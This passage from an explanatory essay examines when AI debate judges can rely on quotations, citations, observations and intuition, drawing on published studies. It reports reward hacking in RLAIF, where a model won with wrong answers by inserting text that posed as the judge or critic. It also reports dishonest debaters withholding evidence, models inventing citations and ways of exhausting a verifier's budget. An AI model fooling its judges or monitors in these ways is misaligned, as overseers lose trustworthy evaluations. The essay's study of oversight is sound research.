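That comparison shows the value of having quotations, but not of checking them. Khan and colleagues came closer to testing the value of checking. They took finished debates on 150 questions and changed the labels on one side's quotations from verified to unverified, or removed the labels, without changing the wording. With the original instructions, the model judge's accuracy hardly changed, and it gave unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones. The group then rewrote the instructions to explain the labels more explicitly and remind the judge of them while it reasoned. With the new instructions, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotations lost their verified label and low when the right side's did.

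A check is therefore useful only if the judge relies on it, but a judge that relies on it will also follow a mistaken label. When quotations from the side arguing for the correct answer lost their "verified" label, the judge was misled, even though the quotations still matched the story word for word. A checking program could mislead the judge in the same way if it rejected a genuine quotation because of a scanning error or a modernised spelling.

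Neither test shows how debaters would behave if they knew nobody was checking, and they might well invent more quotations. Even with the check, weaker debaters more often used quotations that were not in the story, while stronger debaters used longer quotations from it.

These gains come from debates in which the judge lacked the text. Khan and colleagues also tested debate on ten other benchmarks, where the debaters and the judge were the same model and nothing was hidden, and found that it did worse than the best single-model method on nine. In 2024, a Google DeepMind group reported similarly that debate helped judges who could not see an article they needed, but brought little or no gain over answering alone when nothing was hidden. Michael calls the results on such tasks "a little bit disappointing". The mixed results of Elasky and colleagues also come from judges who could see all the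 material. In that setting, a quotation mostly directs the judge to a line worth checking, because judges can read the surrounding lines themselves.

### Genuine quotations for a wrong answer

Khan and colleagues recommend QuALITY for debate experiments partly because a long story usually contains many quotations that make a wrong answer look right. The following example is invented. A ledger has disappeared from an office, and the question is who took it. The correct answer is Tomas, and the story contains this passage:

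> "I took the ledger," Ines told the inspector. Tomas had not slept since Sunday, and she would not let them arrest him again. Everyone knew she had been in the office that evening, but the caretaker had seen the ledger on its shelf an hour after she left. The office key was in her coat, where Tomas had put it.

The dishonest debater argues that Ines took it and offers three quotations.

| Verified quotation | What the debater leaves out |
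|---|---|
| "I took the ledger" | Ines is protecting Tomas |
| "She had been in the office that evening" | The caretaker saw the ledger after she left |
| "The office key was in her coat" | Tomas put it there |

All three quotations pass the check. To a judge who sees nothing else, a confession, an opportunity and a key make a strong case. If the debate ended on any one of these quotations, the judge would rule correctly that the story contains it. The mistake is in the inference from the quotations to the answer, which the program never checks.

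The honest debater can reply with the sentence about the caretaker, which changes what the three quotations are evidence for, even though all three are genuine. The judge still can't rule out a sentence on the next page saying that the caretaker had lost his glasses that week. Any further quotation raises the same doubt, until neither debater has anything to add. The judge can therefore rely on a set of verified quotations only to the extent that the opponent has searched for relevant passages that were left out.

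Khan and colleagues read the 161 wrong verdicts in their main experiment with human judges and saw how often this search fails. The judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. The table shows some of the causes, and one verdict could have more than one.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 74% | – |
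| Honest side chose its quotations badly | 13% | 67% |
| Honest side did not answer the opponent's arguments adequately | – | 26% |
| Judge misread the debate or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |

In debates, the honest debater often failed to use a line from the story that clearly supported the correct answer or disproved the opponent's claim. Some repeated a quotation from an earlier round when they could have offered a new one. In consultancies, dishonest consultants quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided the rest. When judges asked for contrary evidence, they usually didn't get it, and they couldn't tell whether the consultant was honest and had none to give or was dishonest and hiding it.

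Skill at choosing quotations can therefore help or hurt the judge. Khan and colleagues found that model judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as both debaters became more persuasive. Michael's group later confirmed the debate result using debaters it had trained for the purpose. Michael cautions that Khan and colleagues' model judge was far too easy for a consultant to exploit, since it sided with the consultant about 90% of the time.

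Repeating the debate may recover some of the missing quotations. When Khan and colleagues combined several human verdicts on the same question and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had read a newly generated debate, and Khan and colleagues leave open whether the gain came from having several selections of quotations or several judges. If the debaters overlook the same passage every time, repeating the debate will not reveal it.

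### When no single passage is decisive

For some questions, no single line of the text proves the correct answer. In 26% of the wrong debate verdicts, Khan and colleagues noted that the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% that it required large inferences beyond the text.

Suppose the question is whether a narrator resents her sister, and the evidence is ten slightly cold remarks. Each remark is 1.5 times as likely to appear in the story if she resents her sister as it is if she doesn't. A judge who starts at even odds should move to 60% after one remark. Ten independent remarks multiply the odds by 1.5^10, or about 58, which brings the judge to 98%. The dishonest debater then quotes one warm sentence that is five times as likely to appear if she doesn't resent her sister.

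| Cold remarks the honest debater quotes | Odds after the warm sentence | Probability of resentment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 to 1 | 23% |
| 3 | 0.68 to 1 | 40% |
| 10 | 11.5 to 1 | 92% |

Under a three-snippet limit, as in Parrish and colleagues' first experiment, a judge who weighed this evidence perfectly would pick the wrong answer. In Khan and colleagues' debates, a debater could fit ten short quotations into 450 words, but would have less room to explain them.

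Even with more space, the honest debater would have to persuade the judge that each remark is evidence of resentment and that each adds something to the others. If all ten refer to the same quarrel, together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than one. Small errors in the weights also change the result considerably. If each remark is only 1.2 times as likely with resentment as without it, the ten together multiply the odds by about 6, and the final probability falls from 92% to 55%. A program that can confirm all ten quotations still can't confirm their weights or their independence.

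Narrowing the dispute to a single remark makes matters worse. Whichever remark the debaters picked, the judge would see a genuine quotation that barely supports the answer, just as no single toss shows that a report of twenty heads is false.

The debaters would have to argue about the total itself. The honest debater might claim, for instance, that at least two thirds of the passages about the sister are cold. A program could then list every passage that mentions her and show the judge a random sample, with the surrounding paragraphs. This would keep the debaters from choosing the passages, much as Bob's random choice among Alice's papers did in Li and colleagues' example. The judge would still have to decide whether each passage is cold, and readers can disagree about that without being able to say why.

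## When does a citation settle a claim?

In the hidden-passage experiments, the checking program already had the story, but a judge checking a citation must first find the cited text, which is outside the debate. Finding it confirms that somebody published the result, but a debater who cites a study usually wants the judge to accept the result itself.

### The four claims inside a citation

A debater who cites a source makes four claims: the source exists, it contains the statement attributed to it, the statement is true, and the statement bears on the point in dispute. The following example and the article cited in it are invented. A primary school is considering starting lessons at nine instead of eight, and Alice argues that this would improve grades. She writes that Marlow and Adeyemi (2021) found a 6% rise in mathematics grades after a school made this change.

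| Claim | What the judge does | What the judge finds |
|---|---|---|
| The article exists | Searches for the title | One match, with the right authors and year |
| It contains the finding | Reads the abstract and results | The 6% is for pupils who had slept less than seven hours a night; for all pupils, the rise was 1% |
| The finding is true | Asks whether the later start caused the rise | The school also hired two new mathematics teachers that year |
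| It bears on the dispute | Compares the study with this school | The pupils in the study were 16 |

The first two checks take minutes. The second shows that Alice left out a restriction, but she can correct her figure to 1% and continue.

The third and fourth checks each lead to a new debate. In the third, Bob says the new teachers explain the rise, Alice says they taught only a few classes, and the judge needs more evidence to decide between them. In the fourth, the judge can see that 16-year-olds are not primary school pupils but may not know whether the difference matters for sleep and grades. If Alice answers with a study of younger children, that citation contains four claims of its own.

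The judge can therefore accept as a leaf that Marlow and Adeyemi reported a 1% rise, but not that a later start would raise grades at this school. The outcome also depends on which claim Bob disputes. If he says the article doesn't exist and the judge finds it, Alice wins the round and, under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, the debate, even though nobody has examined the new teachers or the pupils' ages.

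### Invented references

Language models often invent references when they write from memory. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, a peer-reviewed paper from 2025, reports an experiment in which GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on three mental disorders. The model invented 35 of its 176 references (19.9%). It invented 4 of 68 (5.9%) for major depressive disorder and 14 of 48 (29.2%) for body dysmorphic disorder, a less familiar topic.

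In another peer-reviewed study, *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5 for references to support 70 recommendations from orthopaedic guidelines. Only 49.3% of the references were fully correct, which is a stricter standard than whether the source exists. Bernstein and colleagues did not check whether the sources were relevant or supported the recommendations, so they treat the figure as an upper bound on citation accuracy.

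Naser's preprint *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) uses a much larger sample. He collected 69,557 references from ten models in four academic fields and searched for each in three scholarly databases. The share without a confirmed match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The true rates of invention are lower, because Naser counted partial matches as missing and most of those he sampled were real. Every model did worse when asked for recent works than when asked for foundational ones.

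Newer models don't reliably invent fewer citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a preprint on legal citations, found no consistent decline across GPT models. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024. *Who Checks the Citations?* also identified more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations. In court, as in debate, an opponent gains by exposing a false citation. Judges can also impose sanctions, yet such filings keep increasing.

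### Real sources that do not support the claim

Web search makes invented references much rarer but is less effective against unsupported claims. In the preprint *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured the two failures separately. They asked models 100 research questions with two follow-ups each, told them to cite sources, and checked up to five claims per answer. They drew the questions from a pool in which half came from little-cited papers. A judge model searched for each source and read the full text where it could.

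| Model | Web search | Reference failed | Source did not support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | No | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | Yes | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 7.0% | 29.5% |

These questions are hard by design, so the failure rates are probably higher than in everyday use. The gap between the two kinds of failure is more informative. Fan and colleagues suggest that it arises because titles appear widely on the web, while a paper's details often appear only in its full text, which the models frequently couldn't open because it was a PDF.

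One of their examples is a claim that SimpleQA, a set of test questions for language models, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper exists and the reference is correct, so a judge who checked only the reference would have approved the claim. But one of SimpleQA's requirements was that "reference answers should not change over time".

Systems that search the web and write long reports have the same weakness. In a test of 14 models, *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that most links worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest of the three measures. More searching made accuracy worse. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that 12.5% of statements from GPT-5's research mode were unsupported, and that models often cite an irrelevant source when a supporting one exists. If Bob shows that Alice's source doesn't support her claim, the claim may still be true.

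### What a judge with a search tool can catch

A judge can check quickly whether a source exists. Naser's program took a median of 1.2 seconds per reference. It gave each possible match up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and confirmed a match at 80, so a real article cited with the wrong year can pass. An invented title with real authors and a real year earns only 40 points, plus some for any words it shares with a real title.

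Naser then had another model search the web for a sample of the references. All 75 confirmed matches were real, as were 71 of 75 partial matches and 8 of the 75 references that the program had classified as invented. A match is therefore stronger evidence that a reference exists than a failed search is that it was invented. If the judge finds nothing, the debater should have a chance to supply a link or a copy.

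Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder. Fan and colleagues compared their judge model with two postgraduate students on more than 120 claims. The model agreed with the students' joint verdict on 97.0% of references, but on only 87.9% of the questions about support. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the questions about support, so some of the model's disagreements with them may be over cases that people also find unclear. An older method that reads only search snippets reached 81.8%, which suggests that reading the full text helps.

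The students needed around ten hours, or roughly five minutes per claim, because they had to understand the papers first. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, people spent 10 to 60 minutes per review evaluating and fact-checking model answers. A claim that a source supports a statement can therefore be a leaf when the relevant passage is short, but a judge who has to read a whole paper may run out of time.

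Results from medicine are similar. Doctors independently validated the results of the peer-reviewed study *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). In the preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time on whether a source was relevant. None of these comparisons included an opponent. In a debate, Alice could quote the passage she relies on, a program could check her quote against the source, and Bob could point to a restriction she left out, such as the seven hours of sleep.

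The judge has no general way to look up whether a source is right. A search may turn up a retraction or a later study that contradicts the source, but the judge then has to weigh one source against another. A source's authority can also mislead a model judge. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes evidence that models rely too much on authoritative but false legal sources, and that larger models appear more susceptible.

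The mere presence of a citation can cause errors. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested seven models with a set of 220,564 prompts that combined true and false claims with real, invented or no citations. Both real and invented citations raised the models' error rates, while the prestige of the journal or conference made little difference. A judge that cannot look up a citation may therefore do better without seeing it.

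Without a search tool, the judge can still look for inconsistencies. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an earlier finding that models give inconsistent author lists for references they have invented, but accurate ones for real references. A judge could use this in cross-examination by asking several saved copies of Alice who wrote the paper, which might expose a reference she made up on the spot. This check would be much weaker against a model that had learned the same invented reference in training, and it wouldn't test the other three claims.

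### A rule against outside results

The judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by a Google DeepMind group in August 2026, had no search tool. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model's verdicts serve as rewards for training another. The model in training may learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

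The group trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The model played both debaters, writing a solution as Alice and a critique as Bob. The critique was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution by voting eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest. In the baseline, the judge saw Alice's solution without a critique. For comparison, the group also trained a model by checking its final answers against the reference answers.

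| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on problems not used in training |
|---|---|
| Judge, solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge, solution and critique | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on reference answers. The group considers the results after accuracy peaked more important. In the baseline, accuracy fell while rewards kept rising, because Alice was learning to win with wrong answers, for example by inserting comments that posed as the judge or Bob. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. The 2.1-point difference between debate and the baseline comes from four debate runs and three baseline runs, and the group warns that its statistics overstate how certain the difference is.

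Under the rule on outside results, the judge must mark a solution incorrect if it relies on an advanced result without fully proving it. The judge decides which results are advanced. Standard definitions and well-known facts from a typical undergraduate mathematics degree need no proof.

The 2.1 points don't measure the value of this rule, because the judge had it both with and without a critic. The group reports neither a run without the rule nor how often the judge applied it. Alice's standard instructions don't mention the rule, so she would have had to learn it from her rewards.

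The baseline also shows how much the rule does not cover. In one problem, a boss puts nine letters one by one on top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types them from the top when there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible for the remaining letters. Alice assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch and counted 2^7, or 128, possible sets of earlier letters still in the pile. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive later in the afternoon, so the correct total is 704. The judge accepted 128, and the rule did not apply because Alice had cited nothing.

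### What the rule costs

Suppose the question is how many solutions *x*^7 + *y*^7 = *z*^7 has in positive integers. Alice answers that there are none and cites Fermat's Last Theorem, which rules out solutions for every exponent above 2. Her answer is right, but the proof runs to more than a hundred pages, so she can't include it. If the judge treats the theorem as advanced, the rule requires the judge to rule against her. The study measures judge performance by comparing verdicts with reference answers, so that ruling would count as an error.

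Such cases are probably rare in the study, because competition problems usually have solutions that need no advanced theorem. The rule would exclude much ordinary work in research mathematics, since most proofs build on published results. It would be unworkable in medicine or history, because a debater cannot prove, for example, the result of a clinical trial within the debate.

The case for the rule is that it discourages Alice from inventing theorems. When nobody in the debate can look up a citation, the judge sees the same kind of text whether the theorem is real or invented. If the judge accepts such citations, training rewards Alice for inventing whatever theorem she needs. If the judge rejects them, an honest Alice can still win by including the proof when it is short enough. A dishonest Alice would have to write a false proof, with individual steps that Bob can attack and the judge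 may be able to check. However, the rule also rewards Bob for calling any cited result advanced, and a weak judge may believe him.

A judge with a search tool could use a looser rule. The judge can find Fermat's Last Theorem and compare its wording with Alice's in seconds. Mathematicians have accepted the proof for about three decades, so the judge has good reason to trust the theorem without reading the proof. The theorem applies to positive integers and exponents greater than 2, and the judge can see that the question is about positive integers and that the exponent is 7. All four claims in this citation are easy to check. For a theorem from a recent preprint, the judge could check the wording and conditions in the same way, but would still have to decide whether to trust a proof that few people have read.

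## Can an observation serve as a leaf?

An observation, such as a pixel, a log entry, or a measurement repeated on request, can serve as a leaf if it reaches the judge through a trusted channel. A debater can then choose what the judge sees but can't alter it. Without such a channel, the judge has only the two debaters' descriptions of the observation and can't check them against the observation itself.

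Suppose Alice says that a vaccine freezer was too warm at noon on Monday, and Bob denies it. If the judge can open the freezer's own record for that time, the reading there settles the claim, whereas a temperature that Alice types into the debate proves nothing. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), a mathematical study of debate, explains that when the judge can check readings, debaters have little reason to lie about them, because the opponent can point out a lie and the judge can penalise the liar.

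A trusted channel doesn't guarantee that the instrument is accurate. If a thermometer has a typical random error of half a degree, averaging 25 independent readings reduces that error to about a tenth of a degree. But if the thermometer always reads two degrees too low, the average will also be about two degrees too low.

A genuine recording can also leave out what the judge needs to see. Barnes and colleagues mention an AI agent in a three-dimensional simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because the behaviour looked right in the two-dimensional clip the human evaluator saw. In a debate, the opponent could ask for a view from another angle.

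### The experiment with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tested trusted observations in 2018 with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They first trained a small neural network to act as the judge. It learned to recognise digits from four or six pixels, drawn at random from the nonzero pixels that make up the pen strokes. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

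Both debaters see the whole image. One claims the correct digit and the other a wrong one. They take turns revealing a nonzero pixel, and the judge picks whichever of the two digits it rates more likely. The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge while doing so. For each image, Irving and colleagues tried all nine possible lies and counted the image as a loss for the honest debater if any of them succeeded.

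In a harder version, the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | Judge with random pixels | Debate, lie left open | Debate, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In Irving and colleagues' example, the digit is a 5 and Alice claims it is a 6. She reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which fit both digits. Bob answers with pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none. Irving and colleagues explain the result by saying that an image is more likely to contain convincing pixels for the truth than for a lie.

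Part of the rise to 88.9% may simply come from the judge having fewer options. With random pixels the judge chooses among ten digits, but once both debaters have named a digit, it chooses between two. If the liar doesn't have to name one, the judge again has ten options, which makes the comparison with random pixels fairer. In that version, debate still raises the judge's accuracy by 15.0 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four, even though the liar picks half of them.

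The judge in this experiment was trained before the debates and stayed fixed during them. Training it together with the debaters could have made true pixels useless as evidence of what the image showed. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, a 2023 paper on a similar game in which a prover shows a verifier part of an image, notes that without an adversary, prover and verifier can learn to exchange uninformative features. For example, a pixel in the top left corner could come to mean "cat" whatever the picture showed.

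### Why the liar had to commit

A liar who hasn't named a digit can wait to see what the honest debater reveals. If the image shows a 5, the liar might start with pixels that fit both a 6 and an 8. When the honest debater reveals a pixel that rules out the 6, the liar continues with the 8. The honest debater therefore has to guard against nine wrong digits with three pixels. If the liar had committed to the 6 at the start, the honest debater would only have to rule out the 6.

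The liar gains by moving second, when it can respond to each pixel. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 81.5% of games when the liar moved first and 67.4% when the liar moved second. With commitment, it won 90.4% and 87.4%, respectively. Irving and colleagues think commitment is why short debates can work at all, because a debater who declares an argument in advance leaves fewer arguments for the opponent to cover.

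### What the honest debater could not show

Even with commitment, the liar won on 11.1% of the images in six-pixel debates. The successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The judge's mistakes on random pixels had no obvious pattern.

An 8 has most of the strokes of a 5, plus others that close its loops. The clearest way to show that a 5 is not an 8 is to reveal a black pixel where the 8 would have a stroke. The rules allowed debaters to reveal only nonzero pixels, so the honest debater could not do this. Irving and colleagues consider this the likely cause, though they report no run with black pixels allowed to confirm it.

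A restriction on leaves can therefore take away the evidence the honest side needs, even when it applies equally to both debaters. The same could happen with a log. Suppose Alice claims a backup ran every night last week, but Bob knows it didn't run on Tuesday. If debaters may show only existing entries, Alice has six to show and Bob has none. If Bob can ask for every entry from Tuesday, the judge will see that none of them records a backup.

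### When true readings run out

Kovařík and Carey generalise the pixel game. In their model, each debater reveals one true feature of the world per round, and the judge updates correctly on each feature but ignores that the debaters chose which ones to reveal. Suppose the question is whether eight valves are all closed. They are, but the judge initially considers each equally likely to be open or closed. Over three rounds, the honest debater reveals three closed valves, while the dishonest debater reveals irrelevant gauge readings. The judge then sees a 1/2^5 chance that the other five valves are all closed, and so ends the debate about 97% sure of the wrong answer.

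The dishonest debater can also make her opponent waste his readings. She might reveal a warning light on the control panel, which forces him to use a reading to show that an engineer was testing the lamps. Both observations are true, but he has one fewer reading left for the valves. With enough such distractions, she can stall until the debate ends.

Kovařík and Carey suggest letting debaters make larger claims that commit them to details. If the dishonest debater has to say which valve is open, the judge needs to look at only that one.

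### One pixel per debater

In 2018, Irving and colleagues built a website where people played a game of this kind. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge can't see. They talk to the judge and draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Anything they say may be false, but each debater can reveal one pixel during the game, and the website guarantees that its colour is correct.

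Suppose the photograph shows a cat. Alice says it's a cat and draws a small rectangle centred on what she says is its green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to keep inventing details that fit his story until the two disagree about the colour of a particular pixel, and Alice wins by revealing it.

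One pixel each is enough because Alice can describe as many pixels as she likes. If she lies about any of them, Bob can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't reveal one, he concedes that her description is true. The judge can then rely on her description of pixels that nobody has revealed, if Bob knows the picture and wants to win.

Irving and colleagues played the game informally, and the honest debater usually won. They usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information, to give the liar time to invent a consistent picture. They published no win rates and left formal experiments for later.

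Revealing a pixel shows the judge only its colour. If Alice and Bob agree that the pixel is green but disagree about whether it belongs to an eye or to grass, revealing it doesn't help the judge decide who is right. The game works when their disagreement about what something is leads them to disagree about the colour of a pixel.

### How many checks does a judge need?

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little of a debate a judge has to inspect. They count this in bits (yes-or-no values), including the bits that tell the judge where to look.

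Suppose the freezer's record contains 2^20 readings, about a million, each marked as normal or too warm. Alice claims that at least one was too warm. She repeatedly chooses one half of the remaining readings until, after twenty choices, only one is left. The judge reads her twenty choices and that reading, 21 bits in total. If every reading was normal, Alice loses whichever one she picks. Bob never has to show a million normal readings, so he avoids the problem of the honest debater with the eight valves.

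More generally, for any computation with *s* elementary logical operations, the judge has to inspect at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits. For a question that depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge has to inspect at least log₂ *n* bits. The proofs assume that the debaters play perfectly and the judge never misreads a bit.

Real sensors make errors, and a single error can decide this debate. If one of the million readings is wrongly marked "too warm", Alice can search for it and point to it. The sensor's low average error rate doesn't protect Bob, because Alice chooses the reading. He would need the right to call for a second sensor or another kind of evidence.

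Checking at random avoids this selection but is less efficient. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, a 2026 paper on communication between AI agents, models a reviewer who can make a fixed number of checks and chooses at random what to check. If one of ten claims is false and the reviewer checks two, the chance of finding it is one in five. An opponent who knows which claim is false needs only one check.

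### Logs and live environments

In recent work on AI agents, judges can inspect more than pixels. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru et al., 2026) describes Sauron, a system that judges whether an agent has done its task. Sauron can query the final state of the agent's environment and the log of the agent's actions, but each query returns only a limited amount of information.

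In one example, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a savings report, and the agent replies that the report is ready. Sauron finds that the saved report lists an Amazon total of $1,147, but the account data in the log lists $1,832.48. A program can compare these numbers, so the mismatch would make a good leaf. For a less exact claim, such as one about the cause the report gives for the overspending, a separate model checks whether the cited passage supports the claim. Sauron rejects any claim whose source it cannot retrieve.

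Sanayei and colleagues compared five verifiers on 2,586 requirements from 100 tasks, with human judgements as the standard. All five used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Each verifier received an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high if the verifier finds most of the unmet requirements and raises few false alarms.

| Verifier | What it inspects | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Final state and log | 0.96 |
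| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 |
| Archipelago | Changes in the state | 0.92 |
| Autorubric | The agent's response | 0.65 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and log | 0.52 |

Autorubric's weak result shows how little a judge can establish from an agent's own account. Agent-as-a-Judge did even worse with access to the same sources as Sauron, although its designers built it mainly for programming tasks. A judge therefore needs to know where to look, in addition to having access. In a debate, the opponent would point the judge to the relevant evidence, but Sauron works without an opponent. The agents in this comparison also had not trained against Sauron, so the scores don't show how it would perform against a debater who had learned its weaknesses.

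People also miss things in plain view. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that users overlooked small but important errors when they read a detailed display of an agent's steps. With a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, users found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

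A log may also be incomplete. *AgentSpy*, a 2026 paper on monitoring agents, points out that when an agent runs a helper script, its usual log records one command but not which files the script read or which computers it contacted. If Alice claims that the agent never opened a file, the lack of an entry in that log proves little. AgentSpy instead records activity at the boundary between the agent and the operating system, where file access is visible.

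Verifiers differ in how they handle missing evidence. VeriCUA, which checks agents that operate computers, abstains when a recording contains no evidence on a requirement, according to its 2026 paper. Sauron counts a requirement as unmet if its budget runs out before it can confirm the requirement. Under a rule like Sauron's, a dishonest Bob could gain by disputing true claims that take many queries to confirm.

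An AI judge may also trust a faulty instrument. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a 2026 study of where agents' errors arise, cites an experiment with deliberately broken tools in which agents flagged 91% of explicit error messages but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible.

### Descriptions without a trusted channel

In Adhikari and Lapata's *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), two models that could see an image debated a question about it. A text-only model judged from the debaters' arguments and descriptions of the image, so it had no trusted observation. The models debated only questions on which they disagreed.

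| Debater | Accuracy alone | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

Debate helped even though the judge could not check any detail of the picture. However, each model defended the answer it believed, so none had to invent details to support an assigned lie. The results show that a judge can use descriptions to sort out honest mistakes, but they provide little evidence about a debater who lies, for example by describing a green eye as grass, knowing that nobody can reveal the pixel.

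### An observation that nobody can explain

Sometimes an observation settles the original question without a debate. In 2019, Barnes and colleagues tried a question about the counterintuitive behaviour of slinkies. Videos showed definitively what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation. The group dropped the question because it wanted debaters to answer from an understanding of the problem. It did not expect debate to work when the honest side had evidence but no explanation.

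A judge who can watch the video can see what the slinky does without a debate. If the judge can't watch it, one debater may give a plausible but false explanation while the other gives none. The judge also can't learn from the video what a heavier slinky would do, unless somebody can explain why the first one behaves as it does.

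## When may the judge's intuition end the recursion?

For some leaf claims, the judge has nothing to run, look up or measure. To decide whether a remark was an insult, or which of two answers is more helpful, the judge reads the text and forms an opinion. That opinion can end the recursion if the judge is right often enough about the questions debaters bring.

### Claims with no smaller parts

The holiday debate ends on a fairly harmless intuition. Irving and colleagues point out that if the judge can rank any two destinations, two statements are enough to find the best destination. Bob will name a better destination than Alice's if one exists, so Alice can win only by naming the best. Once neither debater has a relevant fact to add, the judge's preference is the answer. The judge may still be wrong about how much they will enjoy Alaska, but the debaters have no better standard to appeal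 to.

Claims about what a text implies are harder. Suppose Alice says that a narrator resents her sister, and Bob denies it. A reader who senses resentment often can't say which words gave that impression, because it comes partly from what they expect of such a story and partly from details of style they didn't consciously notice. So Alice may be right but have no subclaims to offer. If she makes up reasons afterwards, Bob can refute them, and she loses the debate even though her reading is correct.

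The debaters can then only put the whole question to the judge. A judge who has read the story can form an impression just as they did, but one who sees only one paragraph doesn't have the expectations the rest of the story creates and may read the same words differently.

Buhl and colleagues see a similar problem in AI research. An experienced researcher who has seen many projects succeed or fail may sense that a new one is promising, yet be unable to defend that intuition step by step. Their safety case covers only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, not value judgements, but it does include this kind of research taste.

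### Belief bias

The judge's intuition may also reflect what the judge already believed. Belief bias is the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion seems true instead of whether it follows from the premises. For example, many people accept the argument "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers", although the same reasoning would prove that dogs are flowers, since dogs need water too.

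Irving and colleagues worry about debates in which Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. Bob has a sound reply, but it starts from a premise that both debaters accept and the judge doesn't. The judge sees only one line of argument, which may never return to that premise. Irving and colleagues suggest five possible remedies.

| Remedy | What they say about it |
|---|---|
| Take a majority vote of several judges | It may be better than one judge |
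| Give better judges more weight | Cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predict who is less prone to belief bias |
| Change the instructions or the situation | Asking about knowledge instead of belief can raise science test scores; studies disagree on the effect of time pressure |
| Find out which questions people can't judge confidently | Knowing this may be enough |
| Train the judges | People may also improve with practice |

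Voting works only when most judges tend to be right. If five independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each judge's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

Irving and colleagues also expect skilled debaters to learn how to influence the judge's belief bias. This would help if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and do harm otherwise. They write that an honest admission of ignorance is a fine outcome when people can't judge some class of questions, but that "successful lies could be disastrous".

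Giving the judge time to investigate doesn't necessarily correct a mistaken belief. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The participants saw GPT-4's answer, knew it was usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Their research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it.

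The participants averaged 73 to 74% accuracy. Somebody who accepted every answer without research would have scored 75%. Half of the participants also received research suggestions from GPT-4, which brought no overall improvement. Nobody argued against the model, so the experiment doesn't test debate, but it does suggest that a judge shouldn't have to look for the counter-evidence alone.

### The human oracle and "good human input"

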